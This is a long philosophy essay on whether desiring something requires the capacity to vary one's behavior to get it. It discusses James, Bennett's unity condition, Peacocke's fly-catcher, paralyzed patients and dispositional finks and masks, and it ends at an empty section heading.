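# Desire without behavioral flexibility: agents with one option, rigid habits and compulsive wanting

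## Why flexibility is thought to be a mark of desire

Desire, or wanting, is the state of mind of someone who would like a glass of water, a better job or a rival's downfall. A person who wants tea tends to make some, keep thinking about it and find the prospect pleasant. Many philosophers and psychologists treat the effect on behavior as the most important of these, and add that the behavior must be adaptable. According to this claim, the flexibility criterion, a creature desires an outcome only if it can vary its behavior to bring that outcome about. The criterion fits most of what people and animals do to get things, but it fits less well with an animal that has only one way of obtaining food, a wasp that repeats a fixed routine, or a person acting from habit or compulsion. Whether any of these is a case of desire without flexibility depends partly on the facts about them and partly on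 what desire is.

The best-known statement of this idea is in William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), which compares a lover with iron filings. Filings near a magnet fly to it. If a card covers the poles, they press against the card indefinitely, although they could reach the magnet by a short detour round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall in the way, he climbs it or finds another way round. Similarly, air bubbles rising in a pail of water lodge under an upturned jar, while a frog short of breath will explore, swim back down and come up outside the rim. James concludes that for the filings "the path is fixed" and whether they arrive is an accident, whereas the lover's end is fixed and his path can change without limit.

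James meant this as a mark of mind in general, and used it to decide which actions psychology should study. He counted only actions that are done for an end and show a choice of means as "indubitable expressions of Mind". Other actions might also express a mind, but an observer could doubt that they do. James also knew of an argument that would extend the test to the spinal cord. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes had argued that the spinal cord acts with purpose, because a headless frog will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot and, if that foot is amputated, will often use the left one. James reported their argument without taking a position on it.

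Infants seem to use a similar test. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, Csibra (2008) found that infants attributed a goal to a moving box if it slightly varied its approach among the efficient routes open to it, and concluded that variability is the most important behavioral cue to a goal-directed agent. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo and colleagues (2023) showed three-month-olds who could not yet reach for things themselves a person reaching for the same object wherever it lay. The infants inferred that the object was the person's goal. These results concern how observers recognize a goal. Flexibility could be a good cue to desire even if some desires occur without it, just as a limp is a good cue to an injured leg though an injured person who is sitting down doesn't limp. Getting from James's test to the flexibility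 criterion requires a reason to think that flexibility is part of desire itself.

### Action-based theories of desire

The usual reason for treating flexibility as a mark of desire comes from a theory of what desire is. According to Pettit's *Desire* (1998), philosophers in the tradition that descends from David Hume define desire by how it works with belief to produce action, and leave feelings out of the definition. Action-based theories develop this idea by holding that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. This is the most widely held kind of theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009).

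The encyclopedia arrives at it by way of a remark of Elizabeth Anscombe's, that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. Trying is too much to ask. Janet may crave a yellow mango when there are none in the house and she is unwilling to go shopping, so she wants one and makes no attempt to get it. She is still disposed to get one, since she would if it were more convenient. Writing p for any state of affairs, such as Janet's having a mango, the simple theory is:

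> An organism desires p if and only if it is disposed to act so as to bring p about.

The standard objection is that this lets in mere tics. A woman who tends to stutter is disposed to act in a way that brings it about that she stutters. By the simple theory she therefore desires to stutter, and plainly she need not. Many philosophers respond by adding belief:

> An organism desires p if and only if it is disposed to do whatever it believes likely to bring p about.

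The woman who stutters does not meet this condition, because her stutter has no connection with her beliefs about what produces stuttering. If she came to believe that speaking faster, or speaking to strangers, would make her stutter more, she would not do either in order to stutter more. The change that answers the stuttering objection therefore also makes flexibility part of the theory.

Suppose Janet's desire for a mango stays the same all afternoon while her beliefs change. She thinks there is a mango in the fridge, so she goes to the kitchen. The fridge is empty, so she decides the store is her best chance and sets out. The store is closed, so she phones a friend. The same desire has produced three actions that have nothing in common except that Janet believed each, at the time, to be a way of getting a mango. Michael Smith, a leading defender of this version, accordingly treats a desire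 as a bundle of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs, as Holton (2009) summarizes his view in the lecture notes *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*. Jonathan Bennett's unity condition also draws on the way one desire can produce different actions. It requires a belief-desire explanation to unite behavior that no single mechanistic generalization covers.

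However, a creature that does whatever it believes will work, as the theory requires, will vary its behavior only if it at some time believes, or could come to believe, that different things will work. If it can form just one belief about means, "whatever it believes likely to bring p about" picks out one action, and the creature can meet the condition with behavior that never changes. The belief version therefore supports the flexibility criterion for creatures like Janet, but not obviously for all creatures.

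Some action-based theories give even less support to the view that flexibility is a mark of desire. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau hold that a desire is a state with the function of producing certain actions, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on theories of this type, a desire might or might not dispose its owner to satisfy it. A desire could therefore survive the loss of the behavior altogether.

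### Plasticity and persistence

"Flexibility" covers at least two things, plasticity and persistence. Philosophers of biology separated them in the mid-twentieth century, when self-correcting machines such as heat-seeking missiles prompted them to ask what it is for any system, living or not, to have a goal. As *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) restates the two notions, plasticity is reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different causal routes. Persistence is adjusting behavior to overcome disturbances, meaning anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not adjust.

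A commuter's journey shows both plasticity and persistence. She shows plasticity in getting to the office from her home or her sister's, by train or by bicycle. When the train stops two stations short, she shows persistence by getting off and finding a bus. Someone could have much of one and little of the other. A colleague, for instance, might be able to reach the office from anywhere in the city but go home at the first delay.

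Plasticity is a looser notion than James's contrast suggests. Filings on every side of a magnet reach it from different starting points, which is enough to meet the definition, although they lack persistence when a card blocks their way. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, follow James in defining intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means, but they list having several means separately, as "diversity". An animal has diversity with respect to its temperature if it can sweat, pant or move into the shade. Their minimum for intelligence is only persistence and plasticity, so a thermostat qualifies and a piece of granite does not. Above that minimum, intelligence comes in degrees. Their subject is intelligence and goals in biology, and a thermostat is a poor candidate for desire, but the distinction between plasticity and diversity applies to desire too. A creature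 might start from many places and correct for many small disturbances, all by a single method, so it matters a great deal whether the flexibility criterion requires more than that.

The claim that flexibility is sufficient for desire (anything with the right flexibility has a desire) is independent of the claim that it is necessary (nothing without that flexibility has one). Most of the famous difficulties are for the sufficiency claim. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau points out that a marble in a bowl is both plastic and persistent, since it reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns when knocked away, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. Attempts to exclude such systems by adding conditions have gone badly. One proposal requires at least two independent restoring forces, but Bedau gives the counterexample of a steel pendulum hanging over a magnet. Gravity and magnetism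 both pull the bob back to rest, and the pendulum is no more goal-directed than it would be without the magnet.

Warren Quinn's example of a person who compulsively turns on every radio within reach, without any pleasure or satisfaction in doing so, is another such case. Holton uses it to ask whether a disposition to act is enough for wanting. Dennis Stampe's tennis player also belongs here. The player's belief that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault makes the player nervous enough to serve in just that way. All these cases involve the behavior, or something close to it, but arguably not the desire. Under the flexibility criterion, flexibility is necessary for desire but need not be sufficient, so such cases don't refute it, however many there are. Refuting it would take a case of desire without flexibility.

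### What a counterexample must establish

A counterexample must therefore show both that the agent wants the outcome and that it lacks the flexibility the criterion requires. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown, 2019) shows how to argue for both, although it targets a different principle. Millie, eating a cookie, says that she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she is not disposed to drink it. If wanting something meant being disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, Millie could not want to drink milk without being disposed to drink the spoiled milk.

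Millie would happily get fresh milk from the store or a neighbor, so her example does not refute the flexibility criterion. But it shows that the criterion cannot reasonably require someone to be ready to use every available means. Grant and Phillips-Brown also imagine ways someone might resist the example, and these correspond to the replies open to a defender of the criterion.

One reply is that perhaps Millie doesn't really want milk and is speaking loosely, like Brigitte, who lives just outside the city limits and tells people at a party that she lives in Paris. Grant and Phillips-Brown test this by asking what happens when each speaker is pressed. Brigitte has to take her statement back, whereas Millie can say that she wants fresh milk without withdrawing the claim that she wants milk. Denying the desire is more plausible when a person seems to desire that pi be a rational number. No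 action could bring this about, and action-based theorists can answer that it is a wish rather than a true desire. But if the only ground for denying a desire is that the agent is inflexible, the reply is circular, because it makes the flexibility criterion true by stipulation. A fair denial needs independent evidence, such as what the agent sincerely reports, feels or attends to. For animals, the evidence can come from outcome devaluation, in which experimenters make a reward less attractive and test whether the animal still works for it.

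Another reply is that the person does have the desire, along with flexibility that her behavior doesn't show. Suppose Portia wants a Porsche but does not buy one because it would ruin her. She is disposed to buy it, but a competing desire stops her. Similarly, some philosophers hold that even a person who desires the impossible has dispositions to act, though a moderately reasonable person is unlikely to act on them.

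The criterion has to be about counterfactual flexibility, meaning the variation an agent would show if circumstances were different, whether or not it ever shows it. In Israel Scheffler's example, a cat crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges, and its behavior does not vary while it waits. If the cat is after a mouse, the relevant facts concern what it would do if a mouse appeared and ran. A criterion that required actual variation would also imply that a creature that died during its first attempt at anything had never wanted anything.

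But it is easy to attribute too much counterfactual flexibility to an agent. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, warns that if the conditions for triggering a disposition are broad enough, anyone with a desire trivially has a disposition to act on it, because they would bring about what they desire if they were able to. Such broad conditions would make a paralyzed person, or a stone with a wish, as flexible as Romeo. A defender who claims that an agent has hidden flexibility should be able to specify the circumstances in which it would act differently and explain why it would do so with the abilities it already has.

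The remaining reply is to weaken the criterion. Some genuine wants end at the first obstacle. Tugby takes from Lowell Nissen the example of a person who has the goal of unlocking a door and sets out to do it, but would give up if the lock looked forbidding. One could say that flexibility comes in degrees and that a small amount is enough. One could also treat the criterion as defeasible, so that it holds in normal cases but can fail when a specific factor interferes. Grant and Phillips-Brown mention a common device of this kind, the clause "other things equal", and list ways in which things may be unequal: the agent may be unaware of the desire, mistaken about its own beliefs, or unable to do what would satisfy the desire.

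Weakening the criterion also risks making it empty. Tugby considers a proviso that there be no obstacles. The list of possible obstacles is endless, and if an obstacle is just whatever stops the outcome, the proviso reduces to the empty claim that the outcome will occur unless something prevents it. A defeasible criterion is useful only if its defenders can say in advance what counts as interference, because "flexible unless inflexible" excludes nothing.

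### Rigidity of means and rigidity of end

Two kinds of behavior are called rigid, and only the first threatens the criterion. Rigidity of means is pursuing an outcome by one fixed route even when that route fails, as when someone locked out of their flat turns the wrong key in the lock again and again for an hour. Rigidity of end is continuing to pursue an outcome whatever the sacrifice, possibly by many routes, as when someone locked out tries a neighbor, then a window, then a locksmith who charges a month's rent, all to fetch a magazine.

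Mild rigidity about ends is common. *Building momentum* (2025), a computational study of how people pursue long-term goals, modeled the tendency to keep a goal too long as its prospects change. In simulations, the strategy behind this "overpersistence" was not always a bad one, and it did little harm when the prospects changed gradually. People with this tendency may be choosing their goals badly, but the tendency does not prevent them from changing their methods.

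James's Romeo is rigid in this sense, because his goal stays fixed while his means change. Yet he fully satisfies the flexibility criterion, as does the person with the locksmith, however foolish the expense. Someone who cannot stop pursuing a thing is a possible counterexample only if they also cannot change how they pursue it. The person with the wrong key is a more promising counterexample, if they do want to get in and nothing, including a hint about the other key, would lead them to try something else.

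## A creature with only one way to reach its goal

The person turning the wrong key in the lock has other ways of getting in but fails to use them. A creature might instead have only one way of getting a certain thing. By the flexibility criterion, it seems that such a creature cannot want the thing, however regularly it gets it. Jonathan Bennett's unity condition gives a reason to accept this conclusion, but the philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected to the condition by citing such a creature.

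### The unity condition

Bennett concludes in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that when a single physical account matches the account in terms of wants, the physical account should prevail and the talk of wants is false. He thinks it is instructive to describe a thermostat as if it had a mind. In a belief-desire explanation, the thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing a switch will make it warmer, and so closes the switch. Physically, the switch closes when the thermostat's temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, and an engineer can explain why without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. This physical description covers everything the thermostat does.

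Bennett prefers the physical account because its concepts apply more widely and allow more precision. But this reason also seems to count against explaining what foxes and people do by what they want, since every movement of a hungry fox presumably has a physical explanation. Descartes thought that some human behavior has no such explanation, but Bennett finds this incredible. One could also say that people talk of wants only because they don't yet know the physiology, but that would make such talk a stopgap. Bennett answers that explanations in terms of wants group together episodes that physical explanations treat separately. A fox may run, dig, swim or lie still to get food, prompted by different sights, smells and sounds. Physiology is unlikely to reveal anything common to these episodes and no others. Yet someone who knows what the fox wants can predict, in Bennett's words, that "It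 will go after that rabbit somehow".

Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, makes the same point with an imaginary physiologist who has almost perfect knowledge of an animal's brain as a predator approaches. The physiologist can predict that the animal will head for a tree and make climbing movements. But if this prediction is slightly imprecise, it leaves open whether the animal will reach the tree or grip it tightly enough, so the physiologist cannot predict that the animal will do something likely to save itself. An observer who knows only what the animal wants can predict that, but not whether it will climb, swim or lie still.

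The unity condition turns this justification into a requirement. A creature has a goal only if some class of its behavior can be explained by a single account in terms of that goal, but not by any single mechanistic generalization. The thermostat fails this condition, and perhaps a chameleon catching a fly with its tongue does too. A watcher may suppose that the chameleon wants to eat the fly. Bennett then imagines discovering that fairly simple causal links connect the fly's nearness to the tongue's movement, and the fly's position to the tongue's direction. He expects thoughtful people to respond "Oh, so that's all it was!", and treats that response as evidence for the condition.

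This chameleon has some plasticity, because it can hit flies in many positions. But Bennett counts a mechanism with a few adjustable settings as one mechanism, so the unity condition requires more than plasticity.

### Kinds of cue and kinds of movement

For Bennett, a generalization is mechanistic if it links inputs of one sensory kind to outputs of one motor kind. Stimuli of the same sensory kind are alike in themselves, such as dark patches of a certain size or instances of a certain chemical smell. Stimuli of the same evidential kind indicate the same thing, even if they have no sensory quality in common. For example, a paw print, a growl and a sudden silence among the birds may each be evidence of a leopard. Similarly, movements of the same motor kind use the same muscles in the same way, while movements of the same instrumental kind are likely to have the same result. Climbing, swimming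 and keeping still are different motor kinds that may all belong to the instrumental kind "ways of escaping a leopard".

The classification depends on how stimuli affect the animal, not on how they strike an observer. An animal might seem to recognize fear in others from many different signs when it is responding to one smell that all frightened animals give off. A combination of sights can also amount to a single sensory kind. Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, discusses a study of alarm calls in young roosters by the ethologist Peter Marler's group. A rooster that saw an apparent predator was most likely to call if the next cage held a female of its species, less likely if it held a male, and almost certain not to if it was empty. The call was therefore not a simple reflex to predators, but because the rooster could see the next cage, Bennett suspected a built-in response to the two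 sights together. He wanted to know what the rooster would do with only indirect evidence of its neighbor.

*Cognitive ethology* (Bennett, 1983) considers an animal that always responds to one smell with one movement, which usually saves it from leopards. To test whether escape is the animal's goal, Bennett suggests sometimes giving it other evidence of leopards, and sometimes putting it where only a different movement would save it. If it still escapes, either at once or after a few trials from which it could learn, a goal can explain escapes that the rule linking smell to movement can't. An animal capable of only one movement can't pass the part of the test that requires a different one.

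### Peacocke's fly-catcher

Peacocke (1981), in *Demonstrative thought and psychological explanation*, rejected the unity condition for this kind of reason. The condition implies, in words Bennett quotes, that if a creature has "only one way of catching flies", an explanation of its behavior by beliefs and desires is "spurious". Bennett takes this as an appeal to the intuition that such a creature could surely want flies. He agrees that the appeal, if successful, would count against him, because it would show that the condition is not part of what people ordinarily mean by "want". But he thinks the objection fails to distinguish two very different creatures, and four invented fly-catchers illustrate the difference.

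The snapper shoots out its tongue whenever a small dark shape crosses its field of view, and does nothing else to get flies. The detective also has only its tongue, but shoots it out in response to many kinds of evidence, such as the sight of a fly, a buzz behind a leaf, a trembling twig, or another fly-catcher turning to stare at a spot. The hunter uses the same evidence as the detective but has many ways to catch flies, including leaping, climbing, shaking a branch and lying in wait beside rotting fruit. The magician responds to only one cue, a buzz that never varies in pitch, loudness or direction. When it hears the buzz, it leaps, climbs or digs, and usually picks the movement that will catch the fly.

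| | One kind of movement | Many kinds of movement |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of cue | Snapper: fails the condition, and no strong intuition that it wants flies | Magician: impossible, so Bennett sets it aside |
| Many kinds of cue | Detective: looks like a creature with a goal, and meets the condition | Hunter: meets the condition |

If Peacocke's creature is a snapper, Bennett denies that there is any strong intuition that it wants flies. He adds that he "would think worse" of his theory if it credited such a creature with thoughts and wants, or anything like them. If the creature is a detective, he agrees that it seems to have a goal. But no single sensory kind covers all its cues, so it meets the unity condition and is not a counterexample.

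It isn't entirely clear whether Bennett changed his mind to reach this position. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* he presents a similar case, an animal that gives one unvarying warning call on many kinds of evidence. He acknowledges that accepting this case slightly modifies the view in his 1976 book *Linguistic Behaviour*, in response to Peacocke. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations* he says only that he had tended to illustrate the condition with creatures that were complex on both sides, and that he hadn't needed to.

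Bennett dismisses the magician because its success would be "just magic". He argues that if an animal jumps left on one occasion and right on the next, and both jumps succeed, it must be detecting some difference between the occasions. This is convincing if "cue" includes everything that has affected the animal, past as well as present. But a fly-catcher might hear the same buzz twice and dig the second time because leaping failed the first time. Bennett knows that experience can alter an animal's later responses, but he leaves such effects out of his account. If memory is included, a creature can respond to one present cue with several well-chosen movements. This is ordinary trial and error, and a good example of the flexibility James had in mind.

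### Whether varied evidence can replace varied means

The detective meets the unity condition but doesn't obviously meet the flexibility criterion. Romeo can climb the wall or go round it, whereas the detective acts on varied evidence but can catch flies only with its tongue. Bennett therefore answers Peacocke by giving up any requirement that a creature with a goal must have several means of reaching it. If he is right that the detective wants flies, it is a counterexample to the flexibility criterion, unless varying the occasions on which one acts counts as varying one's behavior.

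There is also some doubt about whether the detective wants flies, because responding to varied evidence is a better sign of belief than of desire. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, describes an animal that gives the same cry in response to dozens of kinds of stimulus whose only common feature is that each is evidence of a predator. It is natural to infer that the animal thinks a predator is nearby, but less obvious that it calls because it wants its companions to be safe. Similarly, someone who blushes on realizing that they have made a fool of themselves might realize it from a laugh, a raised eyebrow or an email the next morning, which belong to no single sensory kind. The blush depends on what the person believes, but they don't blush in order to get anything. The detective could likewise have a sophisticated way of recognizing flies that triggers a mere reflex of the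 tongue.

The blush weakens Bennett's reply to Peacocke, since the detective's range of cues might show only that the detective has beliefs about where flies are. The blush doesn't refute the unity condition, because Bennett offers it as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal.

Bennett has a possible answer. He holds that the beliefs that connect directly with wants and behavior are beliefs about means, such as the belief that a call will make one's companions safe. So the detective's cues should be evidence that using its tongue will get it a fly, not just that a fly is nearby. Suppose the detective keeps its tongue in when it can plainly see a fly that is out of reach or behind glass. Then the best description of when it acts will mention what the tongue can achieve. Bennett uses the same procedure to decide whether a monkey's warning cry is meant to make other monkeys believe something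 or just to make them climb trees. He looks for the simplest description that fits all and only the situations in which the monkey cries. A blush does worse on this test, because people blush whether or not it will do them any good.

A creature with one movement can therefore be sensitive to whether that movement will work, by making it on some occasions and not on others. Romeo can still do much more than this. If he could only walk straight ahead, he might sensibly wait for someone to open a gate, but he could not get past a wall that had no gate.

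An animal can have many means to a goal and still lack full flexibility. Bennett imagines "behaviorally frozen" animals with a vast number of built-in links between cues and movements, which let them get food in all sorts of situations. They cannot change any of these links through experience, so if one starts to lead to something unpleasant instead of food, the animal keeps using it. Bennett would bet that no such animals exist, but he thinks they would have goals if they did. Their means would be rigid in one respect, since they could never abandon a technique that had stopped working, but they would easily meet the unity condition.

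They would have goals only if it were no coincidence that so many food-getting links occurred in one animal. Bennett compares a man, Joe, who hates some forty cities for forty separate reasons. By chance, they are the only cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. We can't infer from his hatred of Chicago that he will hate the next city with wards. Wants have to support predictions, so something must explain why the links all serve the same end. Evolution can explain it if the links survived because they got food for the animal's ancestors, and so can the animal's own ability to learn. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, admits that his 1976 account completely overlooked this. That account did use the ability to learn, but to help distinguish wanting something from merely having it as a goal. Bennett still thought this was right, so it may be better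 to say that his frozen animals have goals than that they have wants.

### Whether discovering a mechanism cancels a want

For Bennett, whether a chameleon wants flies depends on whether a single simple mechanism controls its tongue, not on whether anyone knows about that mechanism. If one does, the chameleon never wanted flies, and discovering the mechanism only corrects a mistake. The example can suggest instead that an animal stops wanting things once biologists work out how it functions, and Bennett complains that Donald Davidson misread him in roughly this way.

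In *Racionalne životinje*, a translation of his paper "Rational Animals", Davidson cites Bennett for the view that we are justified in explaining animals' behavior by beliefs and desires because these explanations succeed and we have no practical alternative. Davidson agrees that this justifies the method, but points out that someone ignorant of engineering might have no better way to explain a heat-seeking missile's movements than to suppose that it wants to destroy an airplane. This person would be justified but wrong. Bennett could agree, but the justification Davidson discusses is close to the stopgap that Bennett rejects, and it would no longer hold once a better explanation came along.

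Bennett also uses "single mechanism" in a narrower sense than the phrase suggests. He thinks any creature with wants is a tight cluster of many mechanisms, which may share most of their physical parts. So if a single rule linking one kind of sensory input to one kind of movement covered all of a fox's hunting, that would be evidence against its wanting food, but control by a single brain is not.

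Biologists might find that the buzz, the trembling twig and all the other cues come with a faint smell of fly, and that the detective responds only to the smell. It would then have less counterfactual flexibility than it seemed to have, since without the smell it would ignore the buzz and the twig. Bennett considers this possibility for his animal with the warning cry, and agrees that a hidden smell or high-pitched sound would bring all its cries back under a single stimulus-response rule. If biologists instead traced every nerve pathway by which the detective combines its different clues, they would have no reason to think it less flexible. "Oh, so that's all it was!" is a reasonable response to the smell but not to the map of its nerves, which suggests that a narrow range of possible behavior counts against a want, but a physical explanation does not.

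Bennett concedes that the range can be more or less narrow, so his distinction is a matter of degree. He rejects talk of wants when it matches only one mechanism, welcomes it when thousands are at work, and calls it "permissible but not very good" for many cases in between. He still rejects it for the thermostat. A fly-catcher that responded to three or four kinds of cue would be one of the in-between cases.

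Bennett's argument also assumes that explaining behavior by wants competes with explaining it by a mechanism. Daniel Dennett, who describes even thermostats in terms of beliefs and desires, comes close to sharing this assumption. Bennett quotes him as accepting that confirming a much too simple mechanical explanation disconfirms the more elaborate one. Hurley's *Making Sense of Animals* offers a way to resist the assumption by distinguishing explanations that make sense of an animal's actions from explanations of how the animal works. Hurley allows that animals without conceptual abilities can act for reasons of their own. On this view, describing the snapper's mechanism does not by itself rule out its having a reason. But explanations by reasons, as Hurley understands them, appeal to states that depend on one another and are subject to standards of rationality. A single link between a dark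 shape and a tongue movement involves little such dependence and gives those standards little to apply to.

Bennett may also have too few categories. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill argues that there are at least two kinds of purposive action, and notes that the behavior usually contrasted with purposive action is a mixed group, including reflexes, learned responses and some actions that bring rewards. If so, a snapper could differ from a hunter without being like a thermostat.

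### One simple routine in a complex life

Peacocke also doesn't say what his creature does when it is not catching flies. It might do nothing else of interest, or it might find water, choose nesting sites and court mates in many different ways, but catch flies only by flicking its tongue.

In his comments on Dennett, Bennett discusses an animal that usually catches flies but sometimes takes in a piece of bark that the wind has blown past. It may want flies and mistake the bark for one, or it may want anything small and dark. If it has other ways of eating flies, and passes up other chances to eat bark, then it probably wants flies. An animal with only one way of catching flies, and no other dealings with flies or bark, gives no such evidence, so it is hard to tell what it wants, or whether it wants anything. Bennett first suggests that perhaps we should not speak of wants in such a case.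 But if the rest of the animal's behavior is complex enough to show beliefs and desires, he thinks it may be reasonable to extend them to its fly-catching, even if nothing settles whether it wants flies or small dark things.

This concedes a good deal to Peacocke, because it allows an animal to want flies even though its fly-catching, taken alone, would fail the unity condition. The flexibility criterion would have to change too, since it requires a creature to be flexible in pursuing each thing it desires, and this animal is flexible only in pursuing other things. The change has some merit. An animal that wants water and shelter clearly has the capacity to want things, and its crude way of catching flies may reflect the limits of its body.

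But complex animals have reflexes as well as wants. A person's leg jerks when a doctor taps the knee, and the rest of their mental life, however rich, doesn't show that they want to kick. So the flick of the tongue expresses a want only if it is connected with the animal's other wants and beliefs. A hungry animal that kept its tongue in because the movement might attract a predator would be better evidence of this connection than one that stopped catching flies when full. Stopping when full would not be enough because, as Bennett points out, conditions such as blood sugar can switch a simple link between stimulus and response on and off.

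## Agents whose circumstances leave one option or none

Peacocke's fly-catcher has only one way of getting flies because it has only its tongue to catch them with, whereas a prisoner may have only one way out of a cell because the cell has only one door. The prisoner can still want to leave, since the same man, with the same wishes and intelligence, might be free next week and able to leave a building in many different ways.

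Agents can be short of options for different reasons. The prisoner has lost an opportunity, since he can still walk, climb and talk but has little room to do so in his cell. A patient whose stroke has left her able to move only her eyelids has lost an ability. She can't open the window by her bed, though it opens easily and she would have opened it herself last month. Other agents never had the ability. In *Mental Reality*, the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have thoughts and feelings about the weather but have never been able to do anything.

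Crediting the prisoner with counterfactual flexibility requires imagining a different building. Crediting the patient with it requires imagining a working body, and crediting the weather watchers with it requires imagining a power to act that none of them has ever had. The more the imagined circumstances differ from the actual ones, the less obvious it is that we can learn anything from them about the agent as it is.

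### Many means through one movement

The patient who can only blink can still spell if a nurse recites the alphabet and she blinks at the letters she wants. She has only one movement, like the detective, the imaginary fly-catcher that responds to many kinds of evidence with the same flick of the tongue, but she can use it to produce many different messages. There are about 141 trillion ten-letter strings (26^10), and although most are gibberish, plenty are useful. If the patient wants fresh air, she can spell "window". If the nurse adjusts the blind instead, she can spell "open it", and if the nurse refuses, she can ask for the doctor or complain of the heat.

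In Bennett's terms, her actions belong to one motor kind but many instrumental kinds. The detective's tongue movements all have the same sort of effect, but her blinks have different effects at different moments, and she picks the ones that will get the window open. She is as flexible as Romeo, though slower. So counting an agent's movements is the wrong way to count its means.

Researchers have built similar channels that use brain signals instead of blinks. In *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, a participant with severe paralysis of the limbs and vocal tract spelled sentences by silently trying to say code words, such as "alpha" for "a". Software decoded these attempts from signals in the participant's cortex at 29.4 characters a minute, with a median error rate of about 6 percent. In *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*,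 Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022) used signals from inside the cortex and training with sound feedback to help a patient with no movement left for communication to spell. According to *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis*, the patient selected a group of letters and then a single letter, making each selection twice, once to identify it and once to confirm it.

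It is natural to think that such a patient already wanted things before the equipment started working, and that the equipment gave those wants an outlet. If so, people can want things while they have no means of getting them, and the flexibility criterion can allow for this only by appealing to what they would do if they had the means.

### Goals that are never reached

A defender of the criterion will say that the prisoner would use another exit if there were one. Theorists of goals already needed this kind of appeal to what would happen in other circumstances, to account for agents that have plenty of options but never succeed, so it is more than an excuse for an awkward case.

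The mid-century theories that defined goals by plasticity and persistence relied on patterns in observed behavior. Lowell Nissen called them "trial and success" theories, because an observer could attribute a goal to a kind of system only after watching such systems reach it by various routes and despite various disturbances. But a lot of behavior aims at goals that the agent never reaches, which Tugby calls the problem of failure. One of his examples is a machine whose feedback is so poorly damped that it overshoots its target every time and never recovers. The theories gave no good way to distinguish such a machine from one with no target.

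If behavior can be directed at a goal it never reaches, the same behavior may fit several goals. Israel Scheffler illustrated this difficulty with a cat crouching at a mousehole. If no mouse ever emerges, the crouching is consistent with the goal of catching a mouse, but also with the goal of catching a bird. Andrew Woodfield saw that the obvious remedy was to consider what the cat would do if a mouse appeared.

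The same explanation covers the prisoner and the cat. Both are waiting for something that may never come, and what they want shows in what they would do if it came. Similarly, Tugby points out in *Teleology* that a knife can have the function of cutting even if it is never used to cut anything.

Scheffler wasn't satisfied with the remedy, because the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, and it isn't crouching at the mousehole in order to get cream. This is a serious objection to a theory of what a particular behavior is for, but less serious for a theory of desire, since the cat may well want cream too. People still want a long and healthy life while they are asleep or thinking about something else, and a cat's liking for cream could likewise persist while the cat does something unrelated.

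### Finks and masks

A statement about what an agent would do may still be false of an agent that has the want. Philosophers found the same problem with physical dispositions such as fragility. C. B. Martin's example is a live electrical wire attached to an "electro-fink", a machine that switches off the power at the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until something touches it, even though no current would flow into the conductor. This is a counterexample to defining a live wire as one from which current would flow into a conductor that touched it. A fink, in this sense, is anything that removes a disposition just as the conditions for displaying it arise.

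David Lewis tried to repair the definition by asking what would happen if the object kept, for long enough, the internal property that underlies its disposition. This excludes finks, because they work by changing that property. But it doesn't exclude masks, also called antidotes, which leave the object as it was and block the effect. Alexander Bird's example is a pile of uranium above its critical mass, which is disposed to undergo a catastrophic chain reaction. Boron rods inserted into the pile prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation, but the uranium itself hasn't changed, so it still has the disposition.

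Tugby shows that goals have finks as well. Suppose the cat's owner is standing by with some salmon and will offer it the moment a mouse appears. The cat would lose interest in the mouse, so it is false that the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared, even though it is crouching there to catch one. Tugby gives the same treatment to another of Nissen's examples, a person who has the goal of lifting a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as they tried, though that case looks to me more like a mask.

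 The injured lifter may go on wanting to lift the weight, just as the uranium remains disposed to react.

Suppose now that a second door opens in the prison and three prisoners stay where they are. The first still longs to leave, but his terror of open spaces masks that desire. The second wanted to leave until the door opened, when the thought of having nowhere to go acted as a fink and destroyed his desire. The third has been content in his cell for years. All three respond to another exit in the same way, but only the third had no desire to leave before it opened. To tell them apart, we need other evidence, such as what they say about home.

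Paralysis usually resembles a mask. A patient who wakes during surgery while a muscle relaxant is still working may desperately want the surgeon to stop but be unable to move. The drug blocks the muscles without removing the want, as the patient can confirm afterwards. Milligan makes a similar point about paralyzed people in general, who are frustrated partly because they still have dispositions that don't lead to action. Unlike the rods, which are separate from the uranium pile, a damaged nerve is part of the patient, but wanting the surgeon to stop doesn't depend on that nerve.

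Errors in the opposite direction are also possible. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but would break if struck, because the noise it makes would annoy someone nearby so much that he would tear it apart. Similarly, a guard might drag a prisoner through any door that opened, even if the prisoner didn't want to leave. So it is neither necessary nor sufficient for wanting to leave that the prisoner would leave by another exit.

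One response is to consider many possible situations instead of one. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object has a disposition if it would display it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, which Tugby considers among the more promising proposals. A prisoner who would use most of the exits that might open could then count as flexible even if he would freeze at one of them. But "suitable" is vague, and critics suspect that this version is trivial too. It also doesn't explain how someone who would freeze at every exit could count as flexible.

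### Which changes to the agent may be imagined

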